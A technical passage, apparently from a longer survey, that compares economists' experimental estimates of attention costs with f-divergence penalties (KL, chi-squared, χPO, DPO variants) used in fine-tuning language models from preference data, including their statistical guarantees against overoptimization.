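Group averages can be misleading. If half the subjects always counted and half always guessed, the group would be right 75% of the time at every reward, even though nobody had an unusual cost. Dean and Neligh therefore compared pairs of reward levels within each subject. Of 221 comparisons, 66 showed a significantly weaker response than Shannon's cost implies, and 8 showed a significantly stronger one. Some screens may also be easier than others, which would make even one person's accuracy less responsive to rewards, but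 Dean and Neligh expect little variation in difficulty among random arrangements of 100 balls. Subjects were more accurate in the first block of questions than later, but leaving out that block did not change the result.

### Costs that fit the weak response

Both pairs of researchers replaced Shannon entropy with a generalized entropy that has an extra exponent, $\rho$. With two equally likely states, the marginal cost of accuracy $q$ is then proportional to

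$$\frac{(1-q)^{1-\rho} - q^{1-\rho}}{\rho - 1}.$$

As $\rho$ approaches 1, this becomes Shannon's log-odds. A larger $\rho$ makes the marginal cost rise more steeply, so increasing the reward raises accuracy by less. Caplin and Dean's best fit was $\rho = 7.01$. In their easier version, this implies an accuracy of about 76% at $2 and 85% at $30, while the best-fitting Shannon cost implies 56% and 97%. Across both versions, the mean squared error in predicted beliefs fell from 0.020 to 0.002. Dean and Neligh estimated a higher $\rho$ of 13.41.

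The exponent $\rho$ is one more than the $\alpha$ of the power family of divergences, so $\rho = 0$ corresponds to chi-squared, 1 to KL and 2 to forward KL. Both estimates are greater than 2, which puts them on the opposite side of Shannon's cost from chi-squared. Under a chi-squared or variance cost, people would become certain at some finite reward, yet subjects playing for a 95% chance of $40 were still wrong a quarter of the time. The experiments are evidence about human attention, not about which penalty trains a better model, so they don't count against chi-squared penalties in fine-tuning.

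Bloedel and colleagues cite the weak response to rewards as one motive for Csiszár information, where the curvature of the conjugate $f^*$ controls responsiveness. Let $s$ be an action's payoff in units of $\beta$, measured from the level at which $t = (f^*)'(s)$. They measure curvature with the Arrow-Pratt coefficient, which economists normally use to describe attitudes to risk:

$$A = \frac{(f^*)''(s)}{(f^*)'(s)} = \frac{1}{t\, f''(t)}.$$

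Raising $s$ by a small amount $\delta$ multiplies the action's density ratio by about $1 + A\delta$. The coefficient is 1 at every ratio for KL, $1/t$ for chi-squared and $t$ for forward KL. In the two-state task with reward $R$, differentiating the optimality condition gives

$$\frac{dq}{dR} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{1}{q\,A_{\text{right}}} + \frac{1}{(1-q)\,A_{\text{wrong}}}\right)^{-1},$$

where $A_{\text{right}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ are the coefficients for the correct and incorrect answers. At an accuracy of 50%, the rate is $0.25/\beta$ for all three divergences. At 90% it is still $0.25/\beta$ for chi-squared, but $0.09/\beta$ for KL and $0.02/\beta$ for forward KL. The wrong answer has the lower density ratio, so a coefficient that rises with the ratio makes the last mistakes slow to disappear. The laboratory data call for a coefficient of that kind.

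These data cannot show which family of costs is right. With two equally likely states and equal accuracy in both, a Csiszár cost and a posterior-separable cost built from the same $f$ are the same function of $q$. Another candidate raises mutual information to a power, so each further unit of information costs more than the last. Dean and Neligh estimated that power at 4.23 and compared the models by the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and the power cost scored 55, generalized entropy 56 and the Shannon cost 379.

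Without a formula, the data only put bounds on the cost of attention. If subjects stop at 67% accuracy for a 5-point reward but reach 75% for 95 points, the extra accuracy must cost them more than it earns at the lower reward and less than it earns at the higher one. Applied to the average accuracies in the table, this reasoning puts the cost of going from 67% to 75% between about 2.5 and 5 points. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) gives general limits on what choices can reveal about attention costs.

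### Options that people should leave unused

An attention cost also predicts which options a person will ignore. Dean and Neligh tested this with 54 subjects, who earned $10 for correctly identifying whether there were 47 or 53 red balls. The probability that there were 47 was 50%, 60%, 75% or 85%. Under any uniformly posterior-separable cost, the beliefs at which a person stops learning should not change with this initial probability. If the initial probability is more extreme than those beliefs, she should never guess the less likely number.

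The experimenters used each subject's choices at 50% to predict that subject's choices in the three other problems. In those problems, between 27% and 35% of the subjects who were predicted to drop the less likely guess did so, compared with between 0% and 13% of those who were predicted to keep it. The difference is in the predicted direction, but most subjects who should have dropped the guess kept it. A few unusually easy screens could have caused some of these departures, since a person might look more closely when the answer seemed obvious.

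Among subjects who should have kept learning, the beliefs behind their choices changed significantly in only one of six comparisons. This is weak support for the theory because two of the three groups had only 10 and 8 subjects, too few to detect modest changes.

Another experiment tested whether adding an option to a menu makes people choose one they would otherwise neglect. Its 28 subjects faced two menus in random order, with 75 questions on each. The smaller menu offered a sure 50 points and an option $b$ that paid slightly less than 50 in one state and slightly more in the other. The larger menu added an option $c$, which paid 100 points in the state where $b$ paid less and nothing in the other. Suppose $b$ pays 40 or 52 points and $\lambda$ is 20 points. Under Shannon's cost, a person never takes $b$ from the smaller menu, because the possible gain of 2 points isn't worth any attention.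 Adding $c$ gives her a good reason to learn about the state, and she then takes $b$ 93% of the time in the state where $c$ pays nothing.

Across four versions of the payoffs, people chose $b$ in its better state more often when $c$ was added, 56% of the time instead of 28%. If people had a fixed amount of information, or if their tastes varied at random, a new option could only take choices away from the old ones. The result is good evidence that people choose how much to learn, but it doesn't favour one information cost over another.

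### Similar states and smooth response curves

Dean and Neligh's fourth experiment tested whether payoffs alone determine behaviour. Its 23 subjects earned $10 for correctly judging whether the number of red balls was above 50. The four versions had between 8 and 20 equally likely counts, from 47 to 54 in the smallest and from 41 to 60 in the largest. Under Shannon's cost, accuracy should be the same at every count, because only the side of the boundary affects the payoff. Instead, each additional ball away from 50 raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

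A neighbourhood-based cost captures this pattern. Dean and Neligh used one neighbourhood for all the counts and a separate one for each adjacent pair. With their fitted parameters, the model implies the following choices in the eight-count version.

| Red balls | 47 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 52 | 53 | 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses "above 50" | 14% | 14% | 16% | 25% | 75% | 84% | 86% | 86% |

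The best-fitting Shannon cost gives a step, with 21% at every count up to 50 and 79% at every count above 50. The neighbourhood cost smooths the step into the S-shaped response curve familiar from perceptual experiments, and lowers the information criterion from 485 to 326. Bloedel and colleagues derive simple conditions under which nested Shannon entropy also predicts an S-shaped curve, so the shape alone is not enough to distinguish it from the neighbourhood cost.

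Neighbourhoods don't help explain the weak response to rewards, because the incentive experiment had only two states. When Dean and Neligh fitted both experiments together, Shannon's cost scored 1,689 and neighbourhoods with Shannon entropy scored 1,690, where lower is better. The score fell to 647 when they combined neighbourhoods with generalized entropy, and to 670 when they combined them with a power of mutual information. A good description of these subjects therefore needs both neighbourhoods and one of these two modifications.

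Shannon's cost may still suit tasks in which no two states look alike. In earlier versions of the paper, Dean and Neligh reported a version of the fourth experiment that used letters instead of coloured balls, so the states had no natural order of similarity, and the systematic violations did not appear. They also describe an experiment by Sandro Ambuehl and colleagues that confirmed two of the Shannon model's predictions about when people take part in risky transactions, though many other costs lead to the same predictions.

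### Do people allocate attention well?

All these estimates assume that people weigh the benefits of attention correctly against its costs. This requires at least that accuracy not fall as the reward rises, and that people make sensible use of what they have learned. In the incentive experiment, 81% of subjects showed no significant violation of either condition, but both are easy to meet. Dewan and Neligh (2019), in *Estimating Information Cost Functions in Models of Rational Inattention*, varied rewards in much finer steps. Most of their subjects also did better as rewards rose, but the evidence was mixed on whether costs were continuous and convex, as most of the theory assumes. For example, a fixed cost of starting to count could make accuracy jump at some reward.

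People may also misjudge their own attention costs. In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) varied the reward for accuracy and asked people how much they would pay to make a task easier. Willingness to pay rose with the reward, but in every experiment it rose less than it would have if people had understood their own attention costs. Experience and feedback did not reliably correct the error. A cost estimated from choices may therefore reflect mistaken beliefs about effort as well as real effort.

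Outside the laboratory, Howard (2024), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, used millions of online chess moves to test whether players weigh the better move they might find by thinking longer against the time they would lose for later moves. Highly skilled players equated the marginal benefit and marginal cost of thinking. Weaker players spent too long on their moves, and players departed further from the optimum when they had less time. An optimizing model may therefore describe experts better than novices, and most subjects in the ball experiments were not experts.

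The laboratory stakes were also small. Caplin and Dean paid for one of each subject's 200 questions, so a $30 prize was worth 15 cents per question on average. Dean and Neligh's subjects, students at two New York universities, had to stay until everyone in the session had finished, which reduced the value of answering quickly. The response to rewards could be much larger or smaller for someone choosing a mortgage.

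## Turning a divergence into a training objective

Economists infer attention costs from behaviour, but developers choose a penalty and have to build it into training. They can subtract the penalty from a learned reward during reinforcement learning, or they can fit the policy directly to people's comparisons of responses, using a loss function derived from the penalty.

### From the KL solution to DPO

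Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced the direct approach in 2023 as direct preference optimization (DPO). It begins with the exact solution to the KL-penalized problem, rearranged to express the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The normalizing constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which is far too many to compute. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. Let $t_w$ be the density ratio of the response that people preferred and $t_l$ that of the response they rejected. The predicted probability of their choice is

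$$\sigma\big(\beta \log t_w - \beta \log t_l\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained and minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(\beta \log t_w - \beta \log t_l)$, which maximizes the probability of the recorded choices. It needs no separate reward model and no new responses during training.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training has made the preferred response 7.4 times as likely as under the reference policy and the rejected one a twentieth as likely. The implied rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the predicted probability that people choose the preferred response is 62%. If they actually choose it 75% of the time, further training increases the difference between the two rewards.

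This loss includes the penalty implicitly. Huang and colleagues prove that any policy is optimal for the reward $\beta f'(t)$ it implies, under the penalty that matches $f$. With that reward, the net gain $r - \beta f'(t)$ is zero for every response, so moving probability between responses cannot improve the objective. A policy trained with DPO therefore solves the KL-penalized problem for some reward, though not necessarily the right one. If the data contain a pair only once, the loss for that pair keeps falling as the predicted gap grows, whatever the value of $\beta$.

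### Extending DPO to other divergences

Wang and colleagues generalized DPO later in 2023, partly because models trained under a KL penalty tend to produce less varied text. Their shortcut formula for the optimal policy gives $r = \beta f'(tZ)$. For the KL divergence, the logarithm turns $Z$ into an additive constant that cancels. For other divergences, $Z$ stays inside $f'$, and estimating it would take many samples for each prompt.

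The exact optimality condition avoids this problem. Written with Lagrange multipliers, it is

$$r(y) = \beta f'(t(y)) + \lambda - a(y),$$

where $a(y) \ge 0$ enforces the rule that probabilities can't be negative. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. The multiplier $a(y)$ is zero for any response with positive probability, but for a dropped response it can be positive, by an amount that the policy doesn't reveal. It then fails to cancel. The condition $f'(0) = -\infty$ rules out dropped responses, which leaves the loss

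$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta f'(t_w) - \beta f'(t_l)\big).$$

Setting $f'(t) = \log t + 1$ gives DPO again. The forward KL divergence replaces $\log t$ with $-1/t$.

The chi-squared divergence has $f'(0) = -1$. In the earlier three-response example, the rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and the chi-squared optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ gives the common, uncommon and rare responses ratios of 0, 8 and 28. The link $t - 1$ then implies a reward gap of 0.8 between the uncommon and common responses, but the true gap is 1. No policy can imply all the true gaps, so even with unlimited comparisons between responses from the reference policy, minimizing the loss would give a policy of about (0, 0.75, 0.25) instead of the optimal (0, 0.72, 0.28).

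### How χPO repairs the chi-squared link

Huang and colleagues' algorithm χPO adds the KL divergence to the chi-squared divergence. The link becomes $\phi(t) = t + \log t$, which falls to $-\infty$ as $t$ approaches zero. In the same example, the optimum under this combined penalty gives the common and uncommon responses ratios of about 0.18 and 6.6. The implied reward gap is $0.1 \times (8.4 + 1.6) = 1$, the correct value.

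The loss for each comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\big[\beta\phi(t_w) - \beta\phi(t_l)\big]\Big),$$

where true rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and the clipping step replaces any gap beyond $\pm 2R$ with the nearer limit. Two true rewards can't differ by more than $R$, so clipping doesn't exclude the right answer. It also stops a single comparison from pushing the gap up forever.

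The KL term can have a smaller positive weight $\gamma$. This changes the link to $t + \gamma \log t$ but does not change Huang and colleagues' statistical guarantee, which the next section covers. The chi-squared term protects against overrated responses. The KL term keeps every response's probability positive, so $a(y)$ is always zero and the reward gaps can be recovered from the policy.

If the policies can represent every candidate reward, DPO and χPO fit the same reward to the same comparisons and differ only in how they turn it into a policy. Changing the link therefore limits how far a faulty reward can move the policy from the reference model, but it doesn't correct the reward.

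### Penalizing the density ratio directly

Developers can also keep the separate reward model and apply the chi-squared penalty during reinforcement learning. Since density ratios average to one under the reference policy, the chi-squared divergence equals $\tfrac12(\mathbb{E}_\pi[t] - 1)$. The objective is then, apart from a constant,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\hat r - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\, t\right].$$

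The penalty is proportional to the expected density ratio, or coverage coefficient, which measures how poorly data from the reference policy represent the new one. Huang and colleagues omit the ½ in this objective, so their $\beta$ corresponds to $2\beta$ in the version with the ½. This approach does not need to recover rewards from the policy, so it can handle dropped responses without the KL term.

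The factor of ½ in the chi-squared penalty matters in code. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) prove a formula for the gradient of any f-divergence. When the divergence is a penalty, the formula implies that the algorithm should reinforce each sampled response according to $\hat r - \beta f'(t)$. For KL this is $\hat r - \beta \log t$ minus a constant, so subtracting the penalty from the reward gives the correct gradient. For chi-squared it is $\hat r - \beta t$ plus a constant. A program that subtracts $\tfrac{\beta}{2} t$ from the reward and treats that term as fixed would apply only half the intended penalty, because it ignores that raising a response's probability also raises its ratio $t$.

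Wang and colleagues tried forward KL and Jensen-Shannon penalties in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and found training unstable when they subtracted the penalty from the reward. They attributed this to the wide range of penalty values, which makes it hard for PPO's value function to predict future rewards, and moved the penalty into a separate loss term. Their printed formula for the unstable version averages $f(t)$ over the trained policy instead of the reference policy, which may also have contributed to the instability.

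Huang and colleagues analyse a smoothed chi-squared penalty that replaces the ratio $t$ with $t/(1+\eta t)$, which never exceeds $1/\eta$. At $\eta = 0.01$, a ratio of 17,000 counts as 99. The capped penalty can still deter enormous ratios because their guarantee for the method requires $\eta \le \beta/(8R)$, in their scaling of $\beta$, which makes the largest possible penalty at least eight times the largest possible reward. Without smoothing, the guarantee would depend on the largest density ratio of any policy under consideration. Their experiments use χPO instead of the smoothed method.

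### Why long responses are difficult

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The density ratio for a response is therefore the product of its tokens' ratios, and the logarithm of the density ratio is the sum of their logarithms. If training makes every token in a 100-token response 5% more likely than under the reference policy, the response's density ratio is about 131, while the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 4.9.

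| Tokens | $\log t$ | $t$ | $t^{1/4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.4 | 11 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 9.8 | 17,000 | 11 |
| 400 | 19.5 | 300 million | 130 |

In DPO-style training, the gradient of the loss depends on how quickly the link changes with $\log t$. This rate, $t f''(t)$, is 1 for KL at any ratio and $1 + t$ for the mixed penalty. A high rate does little harm when a preferred response has a ratio of 17,000, because the policy already predicts the choice with near certainty and the gradient is close to zero. It is dangerous when a rejected response has that ratio, because at $\beta = 0.05$ the gradient on the response's log-probability has a weight of about 865 under the mixed penalty, compared with at most 0.05 under KL.

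Clipping replaces this enormous gradient with zero, because any gap below $-2R$ is set to $-2R$ and small changes to the policy don't alter the clipped value. The pairs that the policy gets most badly wrong then contribute nothing to training until updates from other pairs bring their gaps back within range.

Reinforcement learning has to estimate the expected density ratio from samples, which is also hard. In a simple example, a response has 200 tokens, each a choice between two words. The reference policy picks each word half the time, and the new policy picks the first 60% of the time. The KL divergence is 4.0, and about 50 samples are enough to estimate it with a standard error of 10%. The expected density ratio is about 2,550, but a typical response has a ratio near 56, and roughly half of the average comes from the 0.4% of responses with the highest ratios. Estimating this average with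 the same relative precision would take over 100,000 samples. If the response were twice as long, the KL divergence would double, while the expected ratio would rise to 6.5 million.

Summing a separate chi-squared divergence for each token would avoid the explosion, but the penalty would then act much like KL and lose the ceiling on the whole response's ratio. In the two-word example, each token's divergence is 0.02, so the total is 4.0, nearly the same as the KL divergence. The two are close because all smooth f-divergences with the same curvature are nearly equal when the policy changes each token only slightly.

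That ceiling is strict for long responses. When rewards span $20\beta$, the chi-squared and mixed penalties limit an optimal ratio to 21. Over 200 tokens, this allows each token's probability to rise by only about 1.5% on average, whereas KL allows about 10.5%. An optimal policy under the mixed penalty would never reach a ratio of 17,000 at this setting. A policy can still pass through such ratios during training, because each update also changes responses outside the current batch.

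Huang and colleagues report that density ratios sometimes made training unstable, so they trained with a more general link:

$$\exp\!\big(\mathrm{clip}_{[-88,\,20]}(\alpha \log t)\big) + \gamma \log t.$$

Without the clipping, this is $t^\alpha + \gamma \log t$. They tried $\alpha = 1$, which gives the chi-squared term, and $\alpha = \tfrac14$, which reduces a ratio of 17,000 to 11. Clipping at −88 and 20 prevents numerical errors in the exponential. At $\alpha = 1$ the upper limit takes effect only when the ratio reaches 485 million, so it does little to enforce the theoretical ceiling.

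The smaller power makes training easier but the penalty much weaker. By the same argument that gave the ceiling of 21, an optimal ratio can now reach $21^4$, or about 194,000, which is still far below KL's limit of 485 million. Huang and colleagues say that the weaker penalty has a similar guarantee, but one that improves more slowly as data accumulate. Their list of settings gives values of 1.25 and 2, which appear to be $1 + \alpha$. If so, five of their six combinations of penalty strength and training length used the weaker power, and their results are mostly evidence about a penalty between KL and chi-squared.

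### When the divergence is what training fits

Several methods with similar names use an f-divergence to measure how far the policy is from a chosen target distribution, rather than to penalize departure from the reference policy. Wu and colleagues also distinguish these methods from their own.

Go and colleagues' algorithm, f-DPG, minimizes $D_f(\pi \,\|\, p)$ for a target $p$ that developers can evaluate but can't sample from directly. The target might be the original model's distribution without any texts that contain a curse word, or a distribution in which half of the people mentioned are women. It can also be the familiar $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}/Z$. If the policy can match the target exactly, every strictly convex $f$ gives the same optimal policy, because the divergence is zero only when $\pi = p$.

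Maximizing the KL-penalized reward is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from the exponential target, so KL gives the same result as a penalty or as a fitting loss. For other divergences, the results differ. At $\beta = 1$ in the three-response example, a forward KL penalty gives (0.30, 0.04, 0.66). Fitting the exponential target with forward KL gives (0.67, 0.18, 0.15), the same as fitting it with KL or Jensen-Shannon.

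The choice of $f$ affects the fit only when the policy can't match the target or when training stops before it converges. Suppose a limited model can change the common response's probability but has to keep the uncommon response nine times as likely as the rare one. Fitting with KL moves probability away from the pair that the model can't reproduce accurately, which raises the common response to 73%. Forward KL keeps the pair's total probability correct, so the common response gets the target's 67%.

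The divergence also affects how noisy training is. The gradient formula makes f-DPG equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of $-f'(\pi/p)$. If a long response is 17,000 times as likely under the target as under the policy, this reward is about 17,000 under forward KL, but only about 9 under KL or Jensen-Shannon. If the target gives a response zero probability, the reward is minus infinity under KL, −0.69 under Jensen-Shannon and zero under forward KL. Jensen-Shannon is the only one of the three that avoids extreme values in both cases. Go and colleagues also subtract the average reward, which reduces noise without biasing the gradient.

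*f-PO* (2024) likewise treats alignment as matching the optimal policy's distribution, but it learns from preference data. For pairs of responses, its simplified loss is $f(M)$, where $M$ is the probability that DPO's preference model assigns to the observed choice. With $f(t) = -\log t$, this is DPO's loss. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) points out that the simplified loss does not always preserve the original optimum. One example is the Jeffrey divergence, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, which has $f(t) = (t-1)\log t$. If 75% of people prefer one response, this loss is lowest when the policy predicts 65%, so even unlimited data would leave the implied reward gap too small.

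In Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), *f-GRPO & Beyond*, the divergence compares good responses with bad ones. Their method builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. It relies on a standard formula for the divergence between two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$D_f(P \,\|\, Q) = \sup_T\; \mathbb{E}_P[T] - \mathbb{E}_Q[f^*(T)].$$

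Here $T$ can be any function that scores responses, and the best $T$ equals $f'(P/Q)$. Haldar and colleagues set $T = g(\beta \log t)$, where $g$ is an increasing function they choose for each divergence. Training the policy to maximize the right-hand side makes it score good responses above bad ones. The implied reward is still $\beta \log t$, as with KL, whichever $f$ they use.

In an earlier version of this loss, $P$ is the distribution of responses that people chose and $Q$ is the distribution of responses they rejected. Haldar and colleagues use $g(u) = u$ for both KL and chi-squared. Let $\rho$ be a response's frequency among the chosen responses divided by its frequency among the rejected ones. At the optimum, the response's density ratio is proportional to $\rho^{1/\beta}$ for KL and $e^{\rho/\beta}$ for chi-squared. At $\beta = 1$, moving from $\rho = 1$ to $\rho = 4$ multiplies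 the density ratio by 4 under KL and by 20 under chi-squared, or by about 400 if we omit the ½ as Haldar and colleagues do. Chi-squared therefore favours the best-rated responses more strongly than KL in this loss, although it is more conservative than KL as a penalty.

Their new algorithm, f-GRPO, replaces chosen and rejected responses with responses whose rewards are above and below the current policy's average. These two groups don't overlap, so the divergence between them is as large as possible. In the idealized case of unlimited samples and exact optimization, each step removes all below-average responses, and repeated steps lead to the highest reward available. This holds for every divergence they list, so neither $f$ nor $\beta$ keeps the final policy near the reference. Real training, by contrast, uses small groups and stops early. For learned rewards that may be wrong, they combine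 f-GRPO with the earlier loss in a hybrid, f-HAL, so that human preference data still influence the policy.

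## Statistical guarantees with limited preference data

A learned reward is most accurate for responses that the reference policy often produces, but fine-tuning uses it to score responses from a different policy. There is an upper bound on how much the error can grow as a result, and it depends on the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. This bound is the main theoretical argument for preferring chi-squared to KL. It covers errors from having too few comparisons, but not errors that would remain however much data developers collected.

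### Why reward error grows with the chi-squared divergence

The coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is its expected density ratio,

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[t] = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[t^2].$$

The reference policy has a coefficient of 1, and a policy that always gives the same response has a coefficient of $1/p$, where $p$ is that response's probability under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence is $D(\pi) = \tfrac12(\mathbb{E}_\pi[t] - 1)$, so the coefficient is $C(\pi) = 1 + 2D(\pi)$.

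Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. Let $\delta(y, y')$ be the proxy reward's error in the gap between two responses, and let $\varepsilon$ be the root mean square of this error when both responses come from the reference policy. If $y$ comes from $\pi$ instead, the average error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,\pi_{\text{ref}}}|\delta| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}},\,\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[t(y)\,|\delta|\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[t^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}},\,\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\delta^2]} = \varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}.$$

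The inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz. With a coverage coefficient of 9, the average error can be at most three times $\varepsilon$.

We can get a tighter bound if we only need the error in a policy's average advantage over the reference policy. Applying Cauchy-Schwarz to $t - 1$ instead of $t$ shows that this error is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{D(\pi)}$. A proxy reward whose error increases linearly with $t$ reaches this limit, so no smaller bound can hold for every pattern of error.

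The KL divergence can't replace $D$ here. One policy might make half of the reference policy's responses 1.4 times as likely and the rest 0.6 times as likely. Another might give a 1% probability to a response that the reference policy produces one time in a million, and keep the relative probabilities of the other responses the same. Both have a KL divergence of 0.08 from the reference policy, but the error in average reward can reach only $0.28\varepsilon$ for the first policy and $7.1\varepsilon$ for the second.

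### The guarantee for χPO

Huang and colleagues use this bound to prove a guarantee for χPO, which fits a policy to comparisons using the link $t + \log t$. They assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and $R$. They also assume that the set $\Pi$ of policies under consideration includes the optimal policy for the true reward under the mixed chi-squared penalty. Finally, they assume that no policy in $\Pi$ implies a reward gap larger than some number $V$.

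Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average true reward, $\hat\pi$ the policy that χPO returns, and $\pi_c$ any policy we want to compare it with. Theorem 3.1 gives a bound that holds for every $\pi_c$ at once, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the $n$ comparisons. Up to constant factors, it is

$$J(\pi_c) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \varepsilon_n\sqrt{C(\pi_c)} + \beta\, C(\pi_c) + \frac{\varepsilon_n^2}{\beta}, \qquad \varepsilon_n = V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

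The proof is easiest to follow for a pure chi-squared penalty. The learned policy maximizes the proxy reward minus $\beta D$, so its penalized score is at least as high as that of $\pi_c$. Replacing the proxy reward with the true one changes each policy's advantage over the reference policy by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{D}$. Therefore

$$J(\pi_c) - J(\hat\pi) \le \Big[\varepsilon\sqrt{D(\pi_c)} + \beta D(\pi_c)\Big] + \Big[\varepsilon\sqrt{D(\hat\pi)} - \beta D(\hat\pi)\Big].$$

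The first bracket is how much the penalized score can undervalue the policy we want to match. Huang and colleagues call its penalty term, which grows with $\beta$, the bias. The second bracket is how much the score can overvalue the policy that training returns, the error from overoptimization. We don't know $D(\hat\pi)$ in advance, and it might be large, but $\varepsilon\sqrt{D} - \beta D$ never exceeds $\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$ because the penalty eventually grows faster than the error.

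A KL penalty does not provide this protection. For the policy that assigns 1% probability to a one-in-a-million response, the second bracket could be as large as $7.1\varepsilon - 0.08\beta$. The mixed penalty keeps the protection because it contains the whole chi-squared term. Its extra KL term adds at most $\beta \log C(\pi_c)$ to the bias.

If $\pi_c$ is the reference policy, the first bracket is zero, so the learned policy's true reward can fall at most $\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$ below the reference policy's. More generally, with a well-chosen $\beta$, the number of comparisons needed to match $\pi_c$ to within $\Delta$ is proportional to $C(\pi_c)/\Delta^2$. The known guarantees for DPO depend on the largest coverage coefficient of any policy that training might return, even if a good policy stays close to the data.

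Choosing $\beta$ well is difficult because the best value in the simplified bound, $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{D(\pi_c)})$, depends on how far the best attainable policy lies from the reference. Without knowing that distance, one can set $\beta$ in proportion to $\varepsilon_n$, but the bound is then proportional to $C(\pi_c)$ instead of its square root, which is ten times worse when the coefficient is 100. Huang and colleagues show that when the policies come from a class of reward functions, one value of $\beta$ achieves the better rate against all comparison policies at once. However, that value depends on the unknown true rewards, and they know of no way to find it from data.

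The factor $e^{2R}$ arises because people's choices reveal little about large reward gaps. At a gap of 6, people choose the better response 99.75% of the time, and estimating the gap to a given precision takes about 100 times as many comparisons as estimating a gap near zero. In the theorem, the required number of comparisons grows like $e^{4R}$, which is 55 at $R = 1$ and 485 million at $R = 5$. Huang and colleagues point out that all earlier guarantees for the Bradley-Terry model also have an exponential factor. The theorem is therefore more useful for comparing penalties than for deciding how many comparisons to collect.

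Training with a separate reward model and the smoothed chi-squared penalty removes $V$ from the guarantee. It adds an error that depends on the number of unlabelled prompts, which cost much less than human judgements.

### When a response is missing from the data

Huang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with one prompt and four possible responses, $a_0$ to $a_3$. With $n = 10$ comparisons, the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.4. There are two possible reward functions, and both give $a_0$ a reward of ½ and $a_3$ a reward of 0. The true one gives 1 to $a_1$ and 0 to $a_2$, and the other does the reverse.

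Ten comparisons involve 20 responses, and the probability that neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$ appears among them is $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. If neither appears, the two reward functions fit the data equally well, and training may select the wrong one. DPO and χPO would both select the same wrong reward function, but their resulting policies differ.

| $\beta$ | DPO: $a_0$ | DPO: $a_2$ | DPO: true reward | χPO: $a_0$ | χPO: $a_2$ | χPO: true reward |
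|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | almost 0 | almost 1 | almost 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

The reference policy earns 0.30, and always giving $a_0$ would earn 0.50. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO puts 94% of its probability on a worthless response that nobody has judged. It also lowers the probability of both responses that appear in the data. Researchers have often seen DPO reduce the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses together, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this kind of extrapolation can cause it.

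The mixed penalty is stricter than KL at the same $\beta$, so it is fairer to compare the methods at their best settings. If training settles on the wrong reward function, DPO then earns at most 0.34 and χPO at most 0.37. If training settles on the true one, DPO earns 0.97 at $\beta = 0.1$ and χPO earns 0.62. If both guesses are equally likely, the averages are nearly the same, 0.50 for DPO and 0.49 for χPO. In this example, the chi-squared term limits the loss from a wrong guess but also removes much of the gain from a right one.

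The difference between the methods becomes clearer with more data. In the general version of the example, the reference policy gives $a_1$ and $a_2$ a probability of $1/(2n)$ each, so they remain likely to be missing from the data as $n$ grows. DPO can still do well on this prompt if $\beta$ is about $1/\log n$. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second, equally common prompt, for which $a_0$ has a small reward of $\log 2/(2\log n)$ and every other response has none. DPO learns to give the wrong response on the original prompt if $\beta$ is below $1/(2\log n)$, and it gives $a_0$ at most two thirds of the time on the new prompt if $\beta$ is higher.

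Whatever the value of $\beta$, DPO's loss relative to always giving $a_0$ can't shrink faster than $1/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, whereas χPO's shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Halving the loss takes four times as many comparisons at the $1/\sqrt n$ rate, but at the $1/\log n$ rate it means squaring the number, for example from 10,000 to 100 million.

### Judging a policy by its worst plausible reward

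Another approach keeps the KL penalty but evaluates each policy pessimistically. Among the reward functions that fit the data well, we find the one that makes the policy look worst. We then choose the policy whose worst case is best after subtracting the KL penalty. According to Huang and colleagues, Zhihan Liu and others proved that this method also needs the data to cover only the policy we want to match.

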